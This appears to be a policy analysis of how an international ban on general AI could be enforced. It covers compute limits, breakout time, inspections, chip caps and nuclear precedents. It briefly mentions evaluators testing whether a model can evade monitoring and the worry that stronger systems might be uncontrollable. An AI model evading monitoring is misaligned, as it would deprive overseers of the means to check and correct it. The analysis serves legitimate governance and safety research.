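The most direct reply is to reduce the limit as algorithms improve. To keep effective compute constant, the authority would have to divide the limit by g every year. The table starts from 10²⁴ FLOP and compares the falling limit with Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after 5 years | Limit after 10 years | When one gaming card could reach the limit in a year |
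|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² | After 13 years |
| Threefold | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | After 5 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | After 3 years |

A compulsory update could apply the lower limit to chips in sealed enclosures. But gaming cards have no guarantee processor, and at threefold progress they would matter within about five years. The regime would then have to put locks in home computers or accept that it could no longer enforce the limit.

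The authority would also have to know g, and published estimates differ by a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect sudden accelerations. It usually detected a doubling in the pace within two or three months, but on average it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. A ban would leave fewer new models to measure, and the algorithms that matter most might be secret.

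Companies already face a milder version of this problem with reporting thresholds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic, which had supported a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that 10²⁶ could miss some capable models. Lowering a reporting threshold means some paperwork for developers, but lowering the limit in a ban forces makers of narrow tools to shrink their models or ask for permission. Officials judging those requests can't rely on the operation count to tell a medical model from a general one.

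### Banning research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues would instead try to slow g itself by restricting research. Chips could help by limiting how much compute a researcher uses. Barnett gives the example of a limit of 10²¹ FLOP a month, which one H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed would reach in 29 days. The transformer experiments would have used 4% of that. Even this severe limit would therefore have allowed the transformer, the most important improvement on Barnett's list, and a stricter one would stop ordinary science on the same chips.

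Officials would also have to decide which research to restrict. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) draft a definition for AI companies that leaves room for safety work and narrow products. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, but they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Ignoring those activities is sensible when the aim is to slow a large company, whose progress depends on many big experiments, but Barnett's count suggests that small experiments also matter for a ban that has to last decades.

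The rest of the work would depend on laws, inspectors and research institutions, because a chip can't tell whether a calculation is testing a new training method or an old one. A method that halves the cost of training a language model may do the same for software that reads medical scans, so a ban on publishing it would also make permitted narrow AI more expensive than it could be. Existing AI models could help people continue the research in secret, and McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

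### Judging capabilities instead of compute

A rule based on what a model can do would match the ban's purpose more closely than a compute limit. It would also be less restrictive for narrow tools, because a large protein model could be permitted under a test for generality that a small chatbot failed. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic favours tests of finished models over a limit on any single number. Evaluators with access to the company would also check whether a model can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new systems.

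OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Better algorithms reduce loss, as more compute does, so a loss limit would not become outdated the way a FLOP limit does. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

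Scher and colleagues chose a compute limit because tests of finished models come late. Developers could copy a forbidden model's file before anyone tested it. A regime could combine the two approaches by having inspectors watch every training run above a low compute threshold and using tests during training to decide which of those runs must stop.

Chips could support the tests but not perform them. A guarantee processor could certify that the model in use is the one evaluators approved and refuse to run any other. Every fine-tuned version would then need its own approval, so a hospital that adjusted its scan-reading software each month would need 12 approvals a year. The authority could exempt small changes, but a violator could then combine many of them into a large one.

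## What could make the regime last longer?

A state that unlocks its chips still has to train the forbidden system, and other governments can use that time to stop it. Breakout time is the time from the state's decision to break the ban until it finishes the system. Inspections, informants and caps on chip output can lengthen breakout time or help other governments notice the violation sooner.

### Breakout time in a worked example

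Suppose a state has a secret fab that makes 50,000 H100-equivalents a year, and a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Six months after production starts, the state has 25,000 chips. By the run-time formula, those chips need about two months to train the system with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, so the state finishes about eight months after production starts.

A hastier state would start training with the first chips and add the rest as the fab made them. If every new chip joined the run without delay, the run would take

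t = √(2C / (r × s × u))

where r is the number of chips the fab makes per second and the other letters mean the same as before. The answer is just under five months. Because of the square root, halving the fab's output would lengthen this time by only about 40%. For a state that relies on a fixed stock of chips, halving the stock would double it.

Meanwhile, other governments have to notice the violation, agree on what it means and act. If noticing took three months and the rest took two, they would have three months to spare against the slower plan but would be slightly too late against the faster one. The measures that could surround the chips help in different ways:

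| Measure | How it lengthens breakout time | How it speeds detection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at data centres | The state has to disguise its work, which slows it | They notice an open violation the same day |
| Monitoring from outside the chip | Fewer unexplained chip-hours remain for a secret run | Readings reveal work that the operator did not declare |
| Whistleblowers | The state has to keep its team small | One report can expose a site nobody was looking for |
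| Intelligence agencies | They may sabotage what they find | They can look for hidden sites without the state's consent |
| Caps on chip output | The state collects chips more slowly | An undeclared chip is suspicious in itself |
| A shrinking total stock | The state starts with fewer chips | Inspectors have fewer chips to count |

### Why the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available for a response shrinks during a pause. Two countries stop developing stronger AI when one is six months behind the other and has less compute. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work on the first day, it would catch up with the leader's frozen models in 12 months. But both countries keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that began a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after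 two years would need only 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models would look the same throughout.

Better monitoring can make up for the lost time, but the countries have to pay for it. Gan assigns a value to each outcome and calculates how quickly monitors must find a secret programme to deter cheating. At the start, detection can take 31 months on average. By month 24 it can take only 15, and neither country is willing to pay for detection faster than 18 months. On these figures, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, the agreement would last only 11.

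Gan chose the values for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model's result that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it holds whenever the weaker country's research capacity grows. The window would stop shrinking if that capacity stayed constant, which is a good argument for capping chip output.

In the model, a secret programme still succeeds 68% of the time with the minimum monitoring at the start. Deterrence works only because a country that gets caught loses so much. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would choose. The high chance of success is a serious problem if a single success could be catastrophic.

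### Inspectors and meters at data centres

Governments could use inspectors sooner than any other measure. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, compare eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five protect whistleblowers, and only two cap chip output.

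Koopmanschap and Barten think that cutting the power is a reliable last resort if the chips are in a few monitored sites, because an operator can shut off a whole site from one point. But the operator works for the state under inspection, which could expel the inspectors and keep the power on.

Inspectors also need a way to tell what the chips are doing without reading a company's secret code. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that technicians could add outside existing chips. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and analogue sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use.

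The sensors would help inspectors check for undeclared work. The operator declares every job the chips have done, and inspectors re-run parts of some jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust, to check that the declarations are true. The sensors estimate the total work done at the site. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, the remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

A low compute limit requires this bookkeeping to be very precise. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so 40 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose in that time. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the records would have to be accurate to within 0.4% to rule out such a run. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, an error of 40% would be tolerable. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's expected power use among the unsolved research problems.

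The most encouraging forecast is in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025). It expects that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after five years of serious effort, although they can't today. This holds even assuming that training across many small sites works well, algorithms improve quickly, and armies use AI for secret work. The scheme needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have checked. IFP has recommended that the US government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre together, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without another state's help.

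Politics may limit inspections before technology does. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes the talks on banning nuclear tests in the early 1960s. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests needed inspections, which each side feared the other would use for spying. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

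### Hidden sites and the people who know about them

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

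One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four below that size. Most of the evidence for the 10,000-chip boundary comes from this test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test didn't include deliberately hidden data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

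At the lower end of that range, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a day and a half, and a run of 10²⁶ takes about five months. Satellites could therefore do little to enforce the lower limit. Finding hidden chips would get easier over time if every new chip went into a monitored site, because governments would have to find the hidden stock only once.

Insiders may report secret projects that satellites can't detect. If n people know about a project and each has a probability p of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, an invented figure, a team of 200 has an 87% chance of being exposed within a year, and a team of 20 has an 18% chance. A state that threatened its staff and their families would make p much lower.

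Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, so governments could keep in touch with most of them through interviews. Their proposed agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers and let members demand an inspection within 24 hours when they have a credible concern. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, some of them aimed at secret projects.

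### Which layers of verification fail together

Baker and colleagues organise the options into six layers: security features in the chip, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and they call the six "largely independent". The layers do work in different ways, but some events would defeat several of them at once. The table is an inference from what each layer depends on:

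| Event | Chip features | Network taps | Analogue sensors | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a flaw in the chip's circuits | Fail | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Holds |
| The state rigs the cluster that checks the readings | Hold | Fail | Fail | Hold | Hold | Holds |
| The state keeps old chips at secret sites | Fail | Fail | Fail | Hold | Hold | Holds |
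| A small, loyal team does the work | Hold | Hold | Hold | Fail | Fail | Weakens |
| The state expels the inspectors | Weaken | Fail | Fail | Hold | Fail | Holds |

Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of catching a violation. If all six are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 88%. If the three hardware layers always succeed or fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, the chance falls to 51%. Intelligence agencies are the most independent layer and need no cooperation from the state they watch, but they can't easily prove their findings to a third country.

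Baker and colleagues designed the layers for rules on runs that use thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Layers that worked well at that scale could still miss a run just above the limit.

### Capping chip output and moving the chips

If a fraction d of the world's chips fails each year and fabs make P new ones, the stock eventually settles at

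P / d

With 10% of the chips failing each year, an output of 5 million H100-equivalents would hold today's probable stock of 50 million steady. That output is less than a quarter of what Epoch AI expected from Nvidia alone in 2026. Any lower cap would make the stock shrink. The last column shows how long a state would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if it had hidden 1% of the world's chips:

| Yearly output, in H100-equivalents | World stock after 20 years | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP with 1% of the stock |
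|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50 million | 3 days |
| 1 million | 15 million | 10 days |
| None | 6 million | 24 days |

Even 20 years without new chips would give other governments only three more weeks in this example. The cap would help more against a state that had no hidden stock and needed to collect chips from new production. MIRI's earlier draft treaty treats a complete halt to production as a fallback if governments can't prevent smuggling. In *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, MIRI accepts that this would mean giving up everything useful the new chips could have done.

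A cap does little to stop an open breakout from monitored sites, where a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 35 hours. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, aims to address this by placing each country's chips where that country can't defend them. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its chips as it left so that the other couldn't take them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves of chips agreed in advance.

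*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, defends the idea by arguing that a fight over the sites would be more likely if they were farther from the rival. The scheme would greatly lengthen breakout time if it worked, but it requires two suspicious governments to put enormous investments within easy reach of each other's armies and to trust that the demolition would work.

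### What nuclear safeguards suggest

The nearest precedent for a long-lasting regime is the inspection of nuclear materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. An inspection regime can therefore last for more than 50 years, even through the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

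The nuclear safeguards regime has also missed a good deal. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz when an opposition group revealed it in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

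AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because their supply chain depends on fewer manufacturers. According to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Belfield would use this concentration to limit sales of advanced chips to countries that accept inspections, much as the nuclear treaty makes access to civilian technology conditional on them. But the nuclear regime took decades to build, and Belfield concedes that the case for the AI version would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or training spread across many sites.

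The analogy breaks down most badly for algorithms, because fissile material does not become more potent each year. IAEA inspectors use 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might make a bomb, and that figure can stay the same for decades. A comparable amount for AI would be the number of chips that can train a dangerous system in a year. If the system takes 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 4,000 H100s. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the number would fall to about 16 after five years, which is the number of chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. If algorithms improve 50% a year, it would fall to about 530.

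Nuclear technology has changed too, though more slowly. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with a few per cent of the electricity that older plants used, so secret plants are easier to hide. AI may speed up this change. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models what happens if AI improves states' ability to conceal weapons work faster than it improves inspectors' ability to find it. In its most extreme scenario, the chance of undetected proliferation within ten years is 76%, and a very large investment in detection lowers it only to 59%.

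The nuclear regime has also survived failures. Other countries have lived with North Korea's bombs for 20 years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their own. A ban on general AI would bind the most powerful states too, and its supporters think a single superintelligent system could kill everyone.

### Can a coalition hold without every country?

MIRI argues that the regime can last even if some countries stay out, as long as its members include the countries that make AI chips or already own large numbers of them. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to produce leading chips. The outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out, and members would refuse to rent it computing power.

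MIRI also lists what could go wrong. Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and a member state could secretly run a laboratory there. Companies that ignored the rules could sell better or cheaper AI services. An outsider could keep improving its algorithms until it no longer needed many chips, though MIRI expects this to take many years.

The agreement's rules would apply to members' citizens abroad, barring them from funding, teaching or working for a forbidden project anywhere. Members would block imports of AI services from non-member countries and offer the use of supervised chips to countries that joined. If a country still pursued a forbidden project, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure of hardware. According to MIRI, the agreement recognises a right to carry out narrow military operations against such a project if nothing else works.

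The argument is strongest for countries that have few chips and no way to make them, which is most of the world. It is much weaker for a member that leaves, because a state that intends to build a forbidden system would have no reason to help neutralise its own clusters during its notice period. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world punishes a state that quits, but North Korea still has its weapons despite severe sanctions.

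The regime also needs enough members to last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years.

### A lasting ban or a temporary bridge?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it then. They added that new ways of building AI could make it less effective, especially if they needed far less compute, and that delay would let chips spread. They also declined to predict how well its safeguards would stop secret projects. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that someone was secretly building superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves.

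Since they made that claim, the world's stock of AI chips has probably more than doubled, and developers have learned to build stronger models with the same compute. Neither change refutes the claim, but its limitation to "today" was already important.

Plan A's supporters doubt that any such agreement would last for decades, so they want to use the time to learn how to make stronger AI safe. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and keep improving AI under supervision. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. The improved systems would meanwhile help researchers with the safety work.

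In *Five counterintuitive insights*, the co-author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the slowdown would have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years. An agreement would need a yearly risk of about 1.1%, instead of the implied 6.7%, to have an 80% chance of lasting 20 years. The co-author considers breakdown or degradation a bigger danger than a secret project, which has about a 20% chance of overtaking the deal or forcing its members to abandon it.

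The same person guesses that a well-run version of Plan A would have a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps and 20% for no slowdown. These are one supporter's guesses about their own plan, and the 95% looks very optimistic beside a 50% chance of breakdown. The reasoning behind the ranking is more useful than the numbers. A pause at a low level of capability gives researchers only weak systems to study, and what they learn may not apply to later ones.

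Scher and colleagues reply that the stronger systems might themselves be uncontrollable, or might not solve the problem in time. They regard relying on AI to do the safety research as a gamble with immense stakes. They also think governments would need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power even if the technical problem turned out to be easy.

Whether the ban has an end date affects how long the chips' locks have to hold. Plan A would end 11 years after it began. A programme that started now could have locked chips in wide use by the end of 2034, just before its pause. An open-ended ban would need the locks for as long as the research took.

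### If the ban collapses late

A ban that fails after ten years might leave the world worse off than one that fails after two. The chips built for permitted uses would still exist, and people would have had ten years to improve algorithms. A company free to use both at once could advance very quickly. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang, and the Plan A co-author calls it "dry tinder".

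Suppose that training runs stay below 10²⁴ FLOP for ten years, algorithms improve by 50% a year, and the ban then ends overnight. A company with a million H100s could perform 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. With the better algorithms, that would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of the ban, or 800 times the compute used to train Grok 4. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, this is a jump of about 1.1 units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out more than two years apart.

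AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, argues that such a jump can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if developers can catch up with where they would otherwise have been, so the overhang does no harm if the limit holds.

The catch-up would probably be only partial. Developers learn from each generation of models how to train the next, so a first attempt at a run thousands of times larger would probably waste much of its compute. AI companies also use revenue from each model to pay for chips and researchers, and a ban would cut that revenue. In the example, the company might need several attempts to get the full 1.1 units.

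But a collapse would probably happen because governments had stopped trusting one another, so companies would be racing when they made those attempts. They would also have plenty of chips to run whatever they built. One reader of the AI Impacts article pointed out that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train and only about eight to run.

Capping chip output would reduce the overhang only slightly. If fabs had made no chips during the ten years and 10% of existing chips had failed each year, the company would have about 350,000 chips instead of a million, and the jump would still be more than 0.9 units. Slower algorithmic progress would reduce the jump more. With a million chips and no improvement in algorithms, it would be about 0.4 units.

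How a ban ends matters at least as much. AI Impacts advises governments to decide what will follow a compute ceiling before they impose one, and suggests raising the ceiling gradually or replacing it with safety tests of each training run. Plan A's demolition scheme is meant for the case in which the deal fails and nobody gets to choose how the ban ends. It would destroy most of the chips at that moment, when they would be most dangerous.
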